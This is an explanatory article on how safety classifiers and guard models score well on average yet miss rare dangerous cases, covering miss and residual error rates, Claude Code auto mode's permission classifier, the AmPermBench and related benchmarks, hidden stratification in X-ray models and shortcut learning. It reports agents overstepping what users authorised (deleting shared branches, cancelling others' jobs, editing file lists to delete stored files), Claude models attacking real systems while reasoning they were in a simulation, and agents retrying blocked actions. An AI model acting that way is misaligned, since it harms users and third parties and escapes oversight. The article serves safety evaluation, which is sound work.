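# Why a system that scores as safe on most cases can still hide rare failures

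## What does it mean to judge something safe by its pattern?

A safety judgement labels a text, an action or a situation "safe" or "unsafe". People make these judgements, and so do AI models, which screen what users ask a chatbot, what the chatbot replies, and which commands an AI agent may run on a computer. Nearly all the cases they judge are harmless, so a person or model can judge most cases correctly by learning what harmless ones usually look like, without learning what makes a case dangerous. This gap in what they have learned becomes visible only when a dangerous case looks ordinary.

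In manual mode, Claude Code, Anthropic's AI agent for writing software, asks the programmer for permission before it runs a command. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) says developers face dozens or hundreds of these security decisions a day. Suppose a programmer gets a thousand requests, and 999 are harmless ones to run tests, install a package, or "push" code (upload it to a shared repository). The programmer soon recognizes these requests and approves them at a glance. Then another push request arrives, worded like the others, but it would upload confidential code to a public repository. The danger is in the destination, which a programmer who judges the command by its general look has no reason to check.

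Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes similar cases, adapted from the company's incident log. A user asked the agent to "clean up old branches" (leftover lines of development in a code project). The agent listed the branches on the shared server, matched them against a name pattern and issued a delete command, though the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. Another user asked the agent to cancel a job, and the agent picked the running job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to someone else. Both chores are routine, and someone who had approved a hundred such requests would probably have approved these too.

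Going by the pattern can be reasonable because it is quick, and in the programmer's case it gives the right answer 999 times in a thousand.

### Counting the errors

A guard model labels another model's inputs, outputs or actions as safe or unsafe. Developers typically train one on correctly labelled examples. Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *When Refusal Looks Safe*, describe chatbot guards as a complement to the chatbot's own safety training. These guards classify both the user's prompt and the chatbot's response, and some also report whether the response is a refusal.

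In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier takes the programmer's place in deciding whether each command should run. It reads the user's messages and the agent's commands, and Anthropic instructs it to judge a command by what it would do rather than how it is worded. If the agent writes a script to a file and then runs the file, the classifier has to judge the script. The instruction is meant to prevent the mistake of judging by the pattern, but an instruction alone does not guarantee that the classifier will behave this way.

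We need four counts to describe how well a guard performs. The table below uses invented numbers for a larger sample of 100,000 commands, still with one dangerous command in every thousand.

| | Truly unsafe | Truly safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guard says "unsafe" | 80 | 999 | 1,079 |
| Guard says "safe" | 20 | 98,901 | 98,921 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

The base rate is the share of all cases that are truly unsafe (100 in 100,000, or 0.1%). The false negative rate, or miss rate, is the share of truly unsafe cases that the guard labels safe (20 of 100, or 20%). The false positive rate is the share of truly safe cases that the guard labels unsafe (999 of 99,900, or 1%). Each error rate is calculated from a single column of the table, so changing the base rate does not by itself change either one.

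The residual error rate runs along a row instead. It is the share of cases labelled safe that are in fact unsafe, which here means 20 of 98,921, or about one in 5,000. Anyone who acts on the verdict "safe" has to live with this number, and it does depend on the base rate. With *b* for the base rate, *m* for the miss rate and *f* for the false positive rate,

residual error rate = *bm* / (*bm* + (1 − *b*)(1 − *f*)).

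If the base rate rises from 0.1% to 1% and the guard stays the same, the residual error rate rises from about one in 5,000 to about one in 490. The table also shows that the same facts can sound very different, since a miss rate of 20% and a residual error rate of 0.02% both describe the same 20 commands.

To fill in the left-hand column, someone must know the truth about every case. That is possible in a test, at some expense. In daily use, the 20 missed commands run, and unless someone notices the damage, they look like any other approved command in the log.

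Many guards compute a score and then turn it into a verdict. The threshold is the score above which the guard accepts a case as safe. Raising it makes the guard stricter, so the guard misses fewer dangerous cases but raises more false alarms. (Some developers score danger instead of safety, in which case a stricter guard has a lower threshold.) Anthropic's classifier makes this trade-off in two stages. A fast filter, instructed to lean towards blocking, checks each command that reaches the classifier. A slower stage then reasons at length about the commands the filter flagged and releases the harmless ones. The slower stage never receives the commands that the filter let through, so it can't catch a dangerous command that the filter passed as routine.

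Moving the threshold helps only if dangerous cases tend to score lower than safe ones. If the push to the public repository gets the same score as the ordinary pushes, any threshold that blocks it will also block them.

### Behaving safely, labelling things safe, and feeling safe

People call a system "safe" or "good at safety" for three reasons that are easy to confuse. The system may behave safely, as a chatbot does when it gives no harmful instructions. It may label other things safe, as a guard model or a human reviewer does. Or it may decide that its own situation is safe and act on that decision, as an agent does when it concludes that the database it is working on is only a test copy.

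Behaving and labelling are separate abilities. A chatbot that would never write a piece of harmful advice might still fail to recognise it in someone else's text. The notation in the Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* keeps the two apart. *M* is a model that does useful work, such as an engineering assistant, and *C* is a catastrophe detector that inspects what *M* produces. The quantity of interest is

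P(*C*(*M*(*x*))), with *x* drawn from a distribution *D*,

the probability that the detector fires on the model's output when the inputs come from a given source. The number is a fair measure of *M*'s conduct only if *C* works. For the sake of the example the organisation assumes that *C* has a reasonable chance of catching every catastrophe. Without that assumption, a very low probability could mean a well-behaved model or a poor detector.

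The behaviour of many products depends on a classifier inside them. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes a small system of this kind, built at the research organisation Redwood Research. A language model reads three sentences of a story and proposes a fourth. A classifier is meant to reject any proposal that introduces a physical injury to a character. The system prints only what the classifier accepts, so its safety depends on the classifier, even if the language model often proposes injuries. The paper defines a catastrophic failure as an injurious sentence that the classifier labels as safe.

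An agent's judgement of its own situation is harder to measure, because the agent often gives no separate verdict to log and count. The judgement may be one line in the agent's reasoning, or an assumption that never appears there. One reason Anthropic gives for why an agent may take a dangerous action is an honest mistake of this kind, such as believing that a shared resource exists only for testing. In some of the cybersecurity incidents that Anthropic assessed in September 2026, Claude models attacked real systems while reasoning that they were in a simulation.

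The chatbot, the guard and the agent can all fail by relying on the pattern. A chatbot meets mostly ordinary requests in training, and, as Ziegler and colleagues point out, a failure that never comes up in training stays uncorrected by default. A guard sees mostly harmless cases and may learn what they look like. An agent whose earlier exercises were all simulations may assume the next one is a simulation too. But evidence about one does not carry over to the others. A buyer can't use a guard's low miss rate to predict what the agent behind it will attempt, and an agent's good behavior in testing does not show that it can tell a test from the real thing.

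### When a good average is enough

Whether rare failures matter depends on how much harm a single error does. When a spam filter misfiles a message, its owner loses a minute moving it back, and the filter learns from the correction. Average performance is the right thing to measure for low-stakes decisions like these, where no small number of errors matters much and people can correct the system before the errors add up to anything serious.

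To state the low-stakes goal mathematically, suppose a system makes *T* decisions, each of which can cause a loss of at most *ρ*, and *k* decisions pass before its developers can retrain it on what went wrong. The goal is to keep the total loss, compared with a system that has the right aims throughout, to the order of *ρk*√*T*. Per decision that is *ρk*/√*T*, so with a hundred times as many decisions, the limit on average loss falls to a tenth. Unfamiliar cases do some harm when they first appear, and retraining then teaches the system to handle them. But the goal is only worth reaching if *ρk*, the damage that can happen before retraining, is small compared with everything at stake. One leak of confidential code can break that condition, because retraining can't undo the leak.

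Low-stakes decisions can still cause harm, because thousands of them can together make a situation worse if nobody understands them well enough to correct them.

High-stakes decisions are those where a single error can do irreparable harm. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) note that nearly all of learning theory assumes a learner can make up for any error later. A self-driving car cannot make up for a crash by driving well afterwards. The paper gives the example of a choice between two actions, one of which leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. If the learner can tell them apart only by trying one, it has no safe way to start.

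They also describe a scoring method, used in some research, that hides the disaster completely. It compares a learner only with the best it could still do from its current state. Once a learner has chosen the bad action, it counts as a success from then on, because its remaining options are all equally poor and any choice it makes is the best available.

The size of the harm is a separate matter from its permanence. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, use "catastrophe" for any irreparable harm, and they include serious medical errors and discriminatory sentencing alongside attacks on critical infrastructure. Their model replaces the usual sum of payoffs with a product. Let *μₜ* be the chance of avoiding catastrophe in round *t*, given that none has happened before. The chance of getting through all *T* rounds is then

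*μ*₁ × *μ*₂ × … × *μ_T*.

Enough good rounds can make up for a bad one in a sum, but a single factor of zero makes a whole product zero. Small risks also accumulate, even while the average risk falls. Suppose one system runs for 100 rounds with a 10% risk of catastrophe in each, and a better one runs for 10,000 rounds with a 1% risk in each. The second system's average risk is ten times lower, but its chance of finishing without a catastrophe is practically zero, compared with about one in 38,000 for the first. Plaut and colleagues therefore set a stricter target than an average risk that approaches zero. They want the learner's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe to approach that of a mentor, an expert it can consult.

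### Two numbers instead of one

A formal model from 2016 shows what testing for the high-stakes case has to measure. An agent goes through a series of episodes, each of which produces a transcript of what the agent observed and did, and a reward between 0 and 1. During training, the developers have an oracle, which could be a human quality-control analyst, that can determine whether any given transcript is catastrophic. The oracle can also judge invented transcripts, so the agent can learn about disasters that have never happened. Once the agent is deployed, there is no time to consult the oracle, and a single catastrophic transcript means failure.

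In the version where training comes before use, catastrophes during training carry no penalty. At test time, the agent's performance and its probability of causing a catastrophe are measured separately, so a high reward cannot offset a high risk. Performance has to count because an agent that refuses to do anything might do perfectly on the probability of catastrophe and still be useless.

Ziegler and colleagues set up their story system the same way, with an average-case measure of how well it does its task and a notion of catastrophic failure that it must avoid. They explain that the oracle is unavailable once the system is in use because a developer might pay people to closely examine a few tens of thousands of outputs during training, but could not do the same for the hundreds of millions produced in use.

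In this model, the oracle should label a transcript catastrophic only if the agent made a disastrously bad decision in circumstances it could fairly be expected to handle. The model also requires that some way of acting never leads to catastrophe, whatever the world does. If the oracle judged outcomes alone, no way of acting would meet this requirement, since the world can always produce a disaster that no decision would have prevented. The oracle therefore has to judge decisions, so the guarantee covers only catastrophes that the agent could have seen coming.

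The oracle also judges safety. A human analyst may be good enough as the oracle for a weak system, but a capable system might take a catastrophic action that looks harmless to the analyst. The 2016 model therefore uses a team of people and AI systems that is more competent than the system in training. The team would need to see what an action does. If it also judged by how the transcript looked, the agent would learn from the team's mistaken judgments.

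### What researchers call the problem

The problem has no single name, and the literature on it is scattered. Work on shortcuts studies the cause, which is that a model relies on a surface feature that correlates with the right label in its training data but does not make a case safe or unsafe. Feng and colleagues use the word "shortcut" to describe how some guards treat a refusal phrase as a sign that the rest of a response is harmless.

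The term "hidden stratification" comes from medical imaging. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019) defines it as the presence of unrecognised subsets of cases in the data that may affect a model's performance and patients' outcomes. A subset of cases that share a feature is also called a slice, and its error rate may be far above the average. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) traces many failures on these subsets to shortcuts, such as relying on marks that a particular hospital's equipment leaves on its scans.

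Ziegler and colleagues call the goal "high-stakes reliability", meaning deployment without a single catastrophic failure. Other researchers estimate the probability of such a failure, which may never have appeared in any test. This work is called rare-event or tail-risk estimation, and it includes the Alignment Research Center's detector and model.

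## How can a high overall score hide a serious failure rate?

Accuracy, the share of verdicts that are correct, is the most familiar score for a classifier, but it is a poor guide when nearly every case is safe. Suppose an AI agent proposes 10,000 actions, 50 of them dangerous, and a guard checks them with a miss rate of 17% and a false positive rate of 0.4%. Anthropic published those error rates for Claude Code's auto mode in March 2026, but the 0.5% base rate is an assumption. The guard passes about 8.5 dangerous actions (17% of 50) and blocks about 40 harmless ones (0.4% of 9,950). With roughly 48 wrong verdicts in 10,000, its accuracy is 99.5%, even though it misses 17% of the dangerous actions.

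A rule that calls every action safe gives 50 wrong verdicts, and its accuracy is also 99.5%. The guard stops five in six dangerous actions and the rule stops none, but accuracy barely reflects this difference because a leaked password and a needlessly blocked command each count as one error.

When danger is rarer, the useless rule wins. The guard has the higher accuracy only if it blocks more dangerous actions than harmless ones. With *b*, *m* and *f* again standing for the base rate, the miss rate and the false positive rate, this means

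*b*(1 − *m*) > (1 − *b*)*f*.

This guard is as accurate as a rule that labels every action safe when about 0.48% of actions are dangerous. If one action in a thousand is dangerous, the guard's accuracy is 99.58% and the rule's is 99.9%, so a developer who chose between them on accuracy would switch the guard off.

The residual error rate is more informative. Here it is 8.5 dangerous actions in about 9,919 approvals, or one in roughly 1,170, compared with one in 200 for the rule. Even this rate can sound reassuring until someone multiplies it by the volume of use. Over a million actions with the same error rates, 5,000 are dangerous and about 850 of them pass. The severity of the harm depends on which 850 pass. Anthropic's severity scale for harmful actions ran from overwriting a scratch file to leaking a company's entire source code, and both count the same in an error rate.

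### How small risks add up over many steps

An agent that works for hours takes many steps, and one dangerous step can be enough to spoil the whole job. Suppose each approved step has a 0.1% chance of being dangerous, and the steps are independent of each other. The chance of at least one dangerous step in *n* is

1 − (1 − 0.001)^*n*.

If each step independently has a one in 1,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error is about 10% over 100 steps and 63% over 1,000. To keep the risk over 1,000 steps to 1%, the error rate per step would have to be about one in 100,000.

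The 63% depends heavily on the assumption that steps fail independently. The same average error rate of 0.1% per step could produce a risk per 1,000-step session anywhere from 0.1% to 100%, depending on how the errors are spread across sessions. The risk is 0.1% if the steps in a session all fail together or not at all, and 100% if every session contains exactly one error. For a case in between, suppose one session in a hundred starts from a misunderstanding that makes a tenth of its steps dangerous, and the other 99 contain no dangerous steps. Then only about 1% of sessions go wrong, each with around a hundred dangerous steps.

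Real errors probably cluster to some degree. If a classifier has treated a vague request as permission to delete one thing, it will probably allow the next deletion in the same session. For the same error rate, fewer sessions then go wrong, but the damage in each is greater.

Correlation also matters when an agent retries a blocked action. Auto mode returns control to the user after three blocks in a row. If an agent kept proposing the same dangerous action, and the classifier had an independent 17% chance of missing it each time, the action would get through before the third block 43% of the time. If the classifier always gave the same action the same verdict, the figure would stay at 17%. Anthropic tells the agent to look for a safer path after a block and not to try to get around the block, which should make such repeats less common.

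### The error rates of Claude Code's auto mode

Auto mode sorts actions into three tiers, and the classifier checks only one of them. Tools that can't change anything, such as file reads and text searches, run without a check. So do commands that the user's own settings allow, although auto mode suspends any rule broad enough to permit arbitrary code, such as one that allows every Python command. Edits to files inside the project folder also skip the classifier, because developers can review them later through version control, which records changes to the code. Everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests and file operations outside the project.

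In March 2026 the classifier ran on the model Claude Sonnet 4.6. It checks an action against more than twenty default rules about what to block, then against a short list of exceptions, and then against what the user asked for. Anthropic removes the agent's own explanations from what the classifier reads, so that they can't lead it to a bad decision. It also removes the output of the agent's tools, because a hostile file or web page could carry instructions meant to manipulate the classifier. As a result, if the agent tries to cancel "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that job, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked the name up or invented it.

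Anthropic also tested the classifier with other inputs. It did worse on the test set of dangerous actions when it also read the agent's messages and the tool output. It missed the fewest dangerous actions when it read only the agent's commands, but it then blocked things the user had plainly asked for.

The published figures come from separate test sets for harmless and dangerous actions. An action is "overeager" if the agent was trying to help but went beyond what the user had authorised.

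| Test set | Error measured | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions from Anthropic employees' sessions | Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Dangerous actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | Dangerous actions missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The slower stage can only release actions that the fast filter has flagged, so it removes most false alarms but also lets some dangerous actions through.

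On the 10,000 actions in the earlier example, the fast filter alone would miss about three dangerous actions and block about 846 harmless ones, for an accuracy of 91.5%. Adding the slower stage would raise accuracy to 99.5% but more than double the number of dangerous actions that run. Someone who saw only the accuracy would think the guard had become safer. The slower stage may well be worth adding anyway, since a guard that blocks one harmless action in twelve would be tiresome to work with.

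The 17% comes from 52 actions, of which the classifier missed about nine. If we treat them as a random sample of overeager actions, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 9% to 30%. In the million-action example, 450 to 1,500 dangerous actions would pass at those rates. The false positive rate is much more precise because it comes from 10,000 actions.

The interval accounts only for chance, not for how Anthropic collected the sample. The 52 actions came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so the sample excludes dangerous actions that nobody noticed. If the classifier is also more likely to miss those actions, the true miss rate is higher than 17%.

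The classifier caught more of the synthetic leaks than of the honest overreach, even though many of the leaks were deliberately disguised. Sending confidential data to an unknown address breaks a clear rule whatever the reason. An overeager action is harder to judge because it looks like reasonable problem-solving, and whether it is acceptable depends on what the user meant.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had correctly identified the danger, such as a deletion or a force-push (a command that overwrites the history of a shared branch), but misjudged whether the user had consented. The user might have said "clean up the PR", meaning a proposed code change, without mentioning a force-push, or might have approved a similar action earlier. Anthropic writes that the classifier finds "approval-shaped evidence" and does not check whether the approval covers the damage the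 action could do. Changes to the classifier's instructions had not fixed this without doing more harm than good.

The programmer in the earlier example judged by the pattern, approving a dangerous push because the command looked ordinary. The classifier made a subtler version of the same mistake. It identified the command as dangerous but approved it because something in the conversation looked like permission.

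Whether a 17% miss rate is acceptable depends on what the user would do otherwise. Auto mode is a large improvement for users who would turn off all permission checks, because every dangerous action would then run. Anthropic says it is arguably a step backwards for users who carefully review each command. In a later study, however, auto mode caught far more planted dangerous commands than paid human testers did.

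### A stress test with ambiguous requests

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, April 2026) reported a much higher miss rate. Its benchmark, AmPermBench, has 128 prompts about four tasks: deleting old code branches, cancelling jobs on a computing cluster, restarting services and deleting stored files. The prompts vary in how explicit the request is, how many targets it might match and how much harm a mistake would do.

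One prompt asks the agent to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812". A fixed rule determines which jobs the user has authorised the agent to cancel, based on the ticket number, the owner and the system involved. The agent must not cancel the jobs next to them in the list, which have almost identical names.

The agent attempted 253 actions that would change something. Another AI model, Claude Opus, compared each action with the rule and judged 142 unsafe. A human who checked 50 of its judgments agreed with 44. Auto mode let 115 of the 142 unsafe actions run, a miss rate of 81.0% (95% confidence interval 74% to 87%), and blocked 22 of the 111 safe ones. Because more than half the actions were unsafe, overall accuracy did not hide the misses, and only 46% of auto mode's decisions were correct. The agent safely completed 32.8% of tasks with auto mode and 29.7% with no permission checks.

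Part of the problem was that many of the actions never reached the classifier. Of the 253 actions, 93 (36.8%) were file edits inside the project folder, which auto mode allows without a check. Fifty-one of those edits were unsafe, so even a perfect classifier could not have stopped 36% of the unsafe actions. The classifier allowed 64 (70.3%) of the 91 unsafe actions that did reach it.

The unchecked edits could do damage because the test environment kept its lists of jobs and stored files in the project folder. When the agent couldn't find the usual command for deleting a stored file, it edited the list to remove the file's entry. Of the 78 unsafe actions that got through in the file-deletion chore, 49 happened this way. The agent was using the tool it had, not trying to evade the classifier. The missing commands made this more likely in the test than it would be on a well-equipped machine,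 so the 36.8% figure doesn't estimate how much the classifier misses in ordinary work.

There is also some evidence that the classifier relied on how a command looked. It missed 94% of unsafe actions when the prompt named a single target and 78% when it used a broad description that matched many. Ji and colleagues suggest that a command to delete one named branch looks routine, even if the branch belongs to someone else, while a command with a long list of targets attracts scrutiny. They treat this as tentative because the mix of chores changed along with the number of targets. There was no steady trend within job cancellation alone.

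Ji and colleagues say that their result does not contradict Anthropic's, because the two tests used different workloads. Anthropic's dangerous actions came from ordinary sessions in which an agent happened to overstep. AmPermBench deliberately places authorised and forbidden targets side by side, so that nearly every task turns on the exact limits of what the user allowed. (The paper describes the 17% as a result on production traffic, but it comes from the 52 selected actions, and only the false positive rate comes from ordinary traffic.)

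Both results can be right because a miss rate describes a guard together with a particular mix of dangerous cases. Changing the base rate leaves the miss rate alone, but changing the mix does not. If the dangerous cases fall into groups with shares *w*₁, *w*₂ and so on, and the guard misses each group at its own rate, the overall miss rate is

*m* = *w*₁*m*₁ + *w*₂*m*₂ + …

Suppose a tenth of the dangerous actions in real use were as ambiguous as those in AmPermBench, and the system missed 70% of these and 17% of the rest. It would miss about 22% overall, and the ambiguous tenth would account for nearly a third of all misses. A test set of 52 actions would contain only about five ambiguous ones, too few to reveal the problem.

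These figures describe auto mode in spring 2026. By late November, according to Anthropic's *permission modes* documentation, the classifier ran by default on a newer model, Claude Sonnet 5. The consent rules had also become more specific. For example, a user who writes "you can force-push" authorizes the action only if they name the branch. Claude Code now also shows the classifier whether there are unsaved code changes before running a command that could discard them. File edits in the working folder still skip the classifier, except in certain protected locations, so part of the gap that Ji and colleagues found remains in the design.

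Newer error rates are not updates of the 17%, because they come from tests that didn't use overeager actions from real sessions. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands planted in its study with human testers. On a set of synthetic attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened the classifier, but the company warns against reading the 7% as the rate on real traffic.

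### Failures that gather in one kind of case

Ji and colleagues knew which kind of request they wanted to test. Often, though, nobody knows that a system does poorly on a particular group of cases, so those errors go unnoticed in the average score. Medical researchers call this problem hidden stratification.

The best-known example is *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, by the radiologist Luke Oakden-Rayner and his co-authors. The paper examines a model that checks chest X-rays for several diseases, using a public collection of 112,120 images. One of the diseases is pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, which doctors commonly treat by inserting a tube called a chest drain. In the test set, 80% of the X-rays with a collapsed lung also showed a drain.

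The measure was the AUC, the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen X-ray with the disease a higher score than a randomly chosen one without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1. Unlike accuracy, the AUC does not improve just because healthy cases are common. For collapsed lungs, the overall AUC was 0.87, similar to earlier published results, but it was 0.94 for patients with a drain and 0.77 for patients without one.

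The model performed worst on untreated collapsed lungs, which were the most important cases to catch because they can be fatal. Patients with a drain are already being treated and are usually in little danger. A hospital that bought the model because of its overall score would have had a tool that worked best on patients who had already been diagnosed.

A model can also do poorly on a slice because its cases are rare or hard to see. In the same study, a model for detecting hip fractures had an AUC of 0.994. It found 98.1% of all fractures but only 90.0% of subtle ones. Subtle fractures made up 6% of the test cases and, by those figures, about a third of the misses.

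A model can also do worse on common cases than on rare ones. In a set of X-rays of shoulders, arms and hands labelled "normal" or "abnormal", a model did very well on images with metal hardware (an AUC of 0.98), although these were only 11% of the images. It did worst on degenerative joint disease (0.76), which was present in 43%. The labels probably explain part of the difference. Hardware is obvious, but the original labels marked only 60% of the joint-disease cases as abnormal, so the model learned from many wrong answers. A large gap between slices matters only if errors in the weaker slice cause harm, and Oakden-Rayner and colleagues say this is unlikely here because degenerative disease is seldom urgent.

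Experts can look for weak slices by listing the important subgroups in advance and labeling them in the test data, but they will miss any subgroup they didn't think of. They can also read through the model's errors and look for what they have in common, which is how the chest drain problem was found. But a rare subgroup may produce too few errors for anyone to notice a pattern.

Software can help by clustering cases by the model's internal representation of them, so that experts can examine the clusters with the most errors. Among the collapsed-lung images, drains appeared in 17% of a high-error cluster and 84% of a low-error one, a difference large enough to point a reviewer toward the problem. The same method did not usefully separate the X-rays of shoulders, arms and hands.

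Hospital records don't solve the problem either, because they may not include the features that define a failing subgroup, as *Beyond Metadata* points out. Subgroups also overlap, so a gap that appears to come from one feature may come from another. The mammogram study *Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification* found that architectural distortion, a disturbance in the normal pattern of breast tissue, raised the risk of a missed abnormality even after the researchers adjusted for tissue density, race and age. Density had no significant link with misses, though it did affect false alarms.

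The same thing happens with coding agents. In October 2026, Wu, Chen and colleagues ran auto mode on two collections of tasks (*Shall We Approve?*, 2026). In the first, carrying out a legitimate request naively led to harm, and 14.8% of the tasks ended in harm. In the second, the harmful behaviour was hidden inside a tool that the command started, and 62.7% ended in harm. With no approval step, in a simpler agent setup, the figures were 19.7% and 71.6%. For example, one request was to update a database by running "make migrate". Auto mode allowed the command, which also deleted three tables. Wu and colleagues kept Claude Code's rules and two-stage process but used an OpenAI model as the classifier, so the results are evidence about the design more than about Anthropic's product.

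Every task with a hidden harm had a safe twin with the same request and command, and only the code inside the tool differed. An approver that doesn't see that code can't tell the two apart. Wu and colleagues found that one such approver, which read the whole conversation, reduced harm to 17.6% of tasks but also blocked the harmless command in 61.8% of the twins.

Even that 17.6% was an average over very different groups of tasks. Harm occurred in 4% of tasks when the dangerous code was in a compiled program and in 27% when it was in a Makefile, a file of build instructions. Each group had only about 25 tasks, so these rates represent one harmful outcome and seven, and the true gap could be much smaller or larger. This uncertainty is common when results are split into small groups, which is why *Smart Lies and Sharp Eyes*, a review of AI in cancer pathology, recommends that developers publish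 a confidence interval with every subgroup's error rate.

Breaking a score down by slice still misses any danger the test doesn't cover. Shin (2026), in *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, wrote 64 radiology scenarios, each with a lung nodule and a second, urgent finding such as air leaking into the abdomen. When asked to report everything clinically significant, four language models mentioned the urgent finding almost every time. When asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule, they mentioned it in 8% to 53% of scenarios. The drop varied widely across the seven models in the wider study, and one flagship model usually reported the urgent finding anyway. A test that scored only the nodule work-up would not show which models had left out the life-threatening finding.

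## How does a system come to learn the surface pattern instead of the danger?

The chest X-ray model that did best on patients with drains learned to look for drains during training, without being instructed to. Researchers call this shortcut learning. Safety classifiers learn shortcuts in the same way, and simple arithmetic about training explains why.

### Why a good cue leaves little to learn

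A classifier typically gives each label a probability, and training adjusts the classifier to reduce a penalty called the cross-entropy loss, averaged over all the examples. The loss on one example is −ln *p*, measured in nats, where *p* is the probability the classifier gave the correct label. The loss is 0.69 nats for a coin-toss guess (*p* = 0.5), 0.001 for a confident correct answer (*p* = 0.999), and 6.9 for a confident wrong one (*p* = 0.001).

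Suppose half the training examples are safe and half are unsafe, and a single cue, such as a polite phrase, points to the correct label 99.9% of the time. A classifier that uses only this cue does best by giving a probability of 99.9% to whichever label the cue points to. Its average loss is then

−0.999 ln 0.999 − 0.001 ln 0.001 ≈ 0.008 nats.

The loss can't fall below zero, so learning the true rule that separates safe from unsafe can improve it by at most another 0.008 nats. The cue alone already provides about 99% of the possible improvement over guessing. If the data contain no exceptions to the cue, even that small gain disappears, because the cue and the true rule fit every example equally well.

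Any exception in the training data adds 6.9 nats to the cue-only classifier's loss, so it does affect training. But a large model can also remove that loss by memorising the example, which won't help it with the next dangerous case. Developers can give rare groups extra weight in training if they know which groups are rare.

In each training step, an example changes the model roughly in proportion to how wrong the model was about it. If the model gives the correct label a probability of 99.9%, the example has one five-hundredth of the effect it would have at 50%. Once a quickly learned cue handles most of the examples, those examples contribute almost nothing, and the model gets too little signal to learn other features. This explains why training may stop at the cue, but not why the model learns the cue first.

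*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this effect gradient starvation and demonstrated it with photographs of cats and dogs. The researchers brightened every dog picture and darkened every cat picture, then trained a network to tell them apart. It classified altered test pictures perfectly but failed badly on unaltered ones, so anyone who had tested it only on altered pictures would have wrongly concluded that it could recognise dogs.

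A later paper, *Gradient Starvation* (2020), compares such networks to Hans, a horse that became famous in 1904 for seeming to do arithmetic but was responding to unconscious signals from its trainer. In one experiment, a small network learned to separate two groups of points on a plane. When only a curved line could separate the groups, the network used both coordinates. After the points were shifted slightly so that a straight line was enough, it relied on the horizontal coordinate and ignored the vertical one. Longer training, a different optimiser and several standard methods against overfitting did not change this. The paper also notes that ignoring weaker features can protect a model from learning noise, if the dominant feature is as reliable in use as it was in training.

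In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) proved how strongly training can favor a surface pattern in a simple case. Each example is a list of *d* numbers, each +1 or −1. The correct label depends on whether the first two numbers differ, so neither predicts the label on its own. The third number is the cue, which equals the label in all but a small share *λ* of the examples.

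A two-layer network trained by the usual method learns the cue first, and exponentially fast. The cue then suppresses learning of the true rule. As *d* grows, the network's accuracy approaches 100% on examples where the cue is right and 0% on examples where it is wrong, even though guessing would get half of the latter right. This happens even when the network has about as much data as it would need to learn the true rule without the cue.

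The proof requires the exceptions to become rarer as *d* grows, with *λ* much smaller than 1/log *d*. When LaBonte and Muthukumar kept the share of exceptions fixed, they found preliminary evidence that the network eventually learns the true rule too, without forgetting the cue. Dangerous cases that look ordinary are rare, so the proof's bleaker result probably describes a safety classifier better. But a real guard model is very different from this small network, because it usually starts as a language model that has already learned much of what sentences mean.

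### Shortcuts in safety training

Something similar seems to happen when developers train chatbots to refuse harmful requests. *DeShortcut-Align* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tracked reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer, during reinforcement learning for safety. Over the first 40 training steps, the reward and the refusals of harmless requests both rose quickly, and the models' safe behaviour depended increasingly on the chat template, the fixed markers that software wraps around each message. From step 40 to step 100 this dependence shrank, but the models refused even more harmless requests, which suggests that they were now reacting to sensitive words. After step 100 the reward was close to its maximum and the training signal was weak.

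The stages are one possible interpretation of four curves. Still, the model earned nearly perfect reward while getting worse at telling harmless requests from harmful ones.

Liu and colleagues then tried to remove the shortcuts. They masked one word at a time to find the words that most affected a refusal, and had another model write harmless requests containing those words. They added these requests to the training data, so that training penalized the model for refusing just because a word appeared. They also trained the model to give the same safe answers without the template. In models with 7 and 14 billion parameters, these changes cut refusals of harmless requests by more than 58% and reduced the loss of safety without the template by up to 72%.

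Surface patterns get into the data through the way people build it. *The Autonomy Tax* (2026) describes three that are common in data for defending AI agents against prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads. The attacks in this data often contain stock phrases about ignoring instructions, tend to appear at the end of the input with the output of the agent's tools, and occur disproportionately in security-related tasks. A defence that learns these patterns can miss attacks that lack them and block harmless material that contains them.

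### The refusal shortcut in guard models

Refusals are the clearest example in guard models. To train a guard on chatbot responses, developers need both harmless and harmful answers to harmful prompts. They often get the harmless answers from a chatbot with safety training, which tends to refuse, and the harmful ones from a model without safety training. As a result, refusals in the training data are almost always labelled harmless.

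Feng and colleagues counted the labels on refusals to harmful prompts in two widely used training sets. WildGuardMix has 21,286 responses to harmful prompts, of which 10,651 are refusals, all labeled "unharmful". GR-Train has 19,750 refusals to harmful prompts, and only 114 (0.58%) are labeled "harmful". By the loss argument, checking whether the rest of the response is harmful can lower a guard's average training loss on these refusals by at most about 0.036 nats in GR-Train and not at all in WildGuardMix.

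Labeling every refusal harmless and every other response harmful would be correct for 89% of these WildGuardMix responses and 93% of those in GR-Train. But a response that contains a refusal phrase can still be harmful, for example if it opens with an apology and then gives the dangerous advice.

To test whether guards had learned this rule, the researchers took responses labeled harmful in human-checked test sets and added one sentence to each, changing nothing else. The sentence was either one of three refusals, such as "I cannot fulfill your request," or one of three controls, such as "The capital of France is Paris." The controls measure how often a guard changes its verdict merely because the text has changed.

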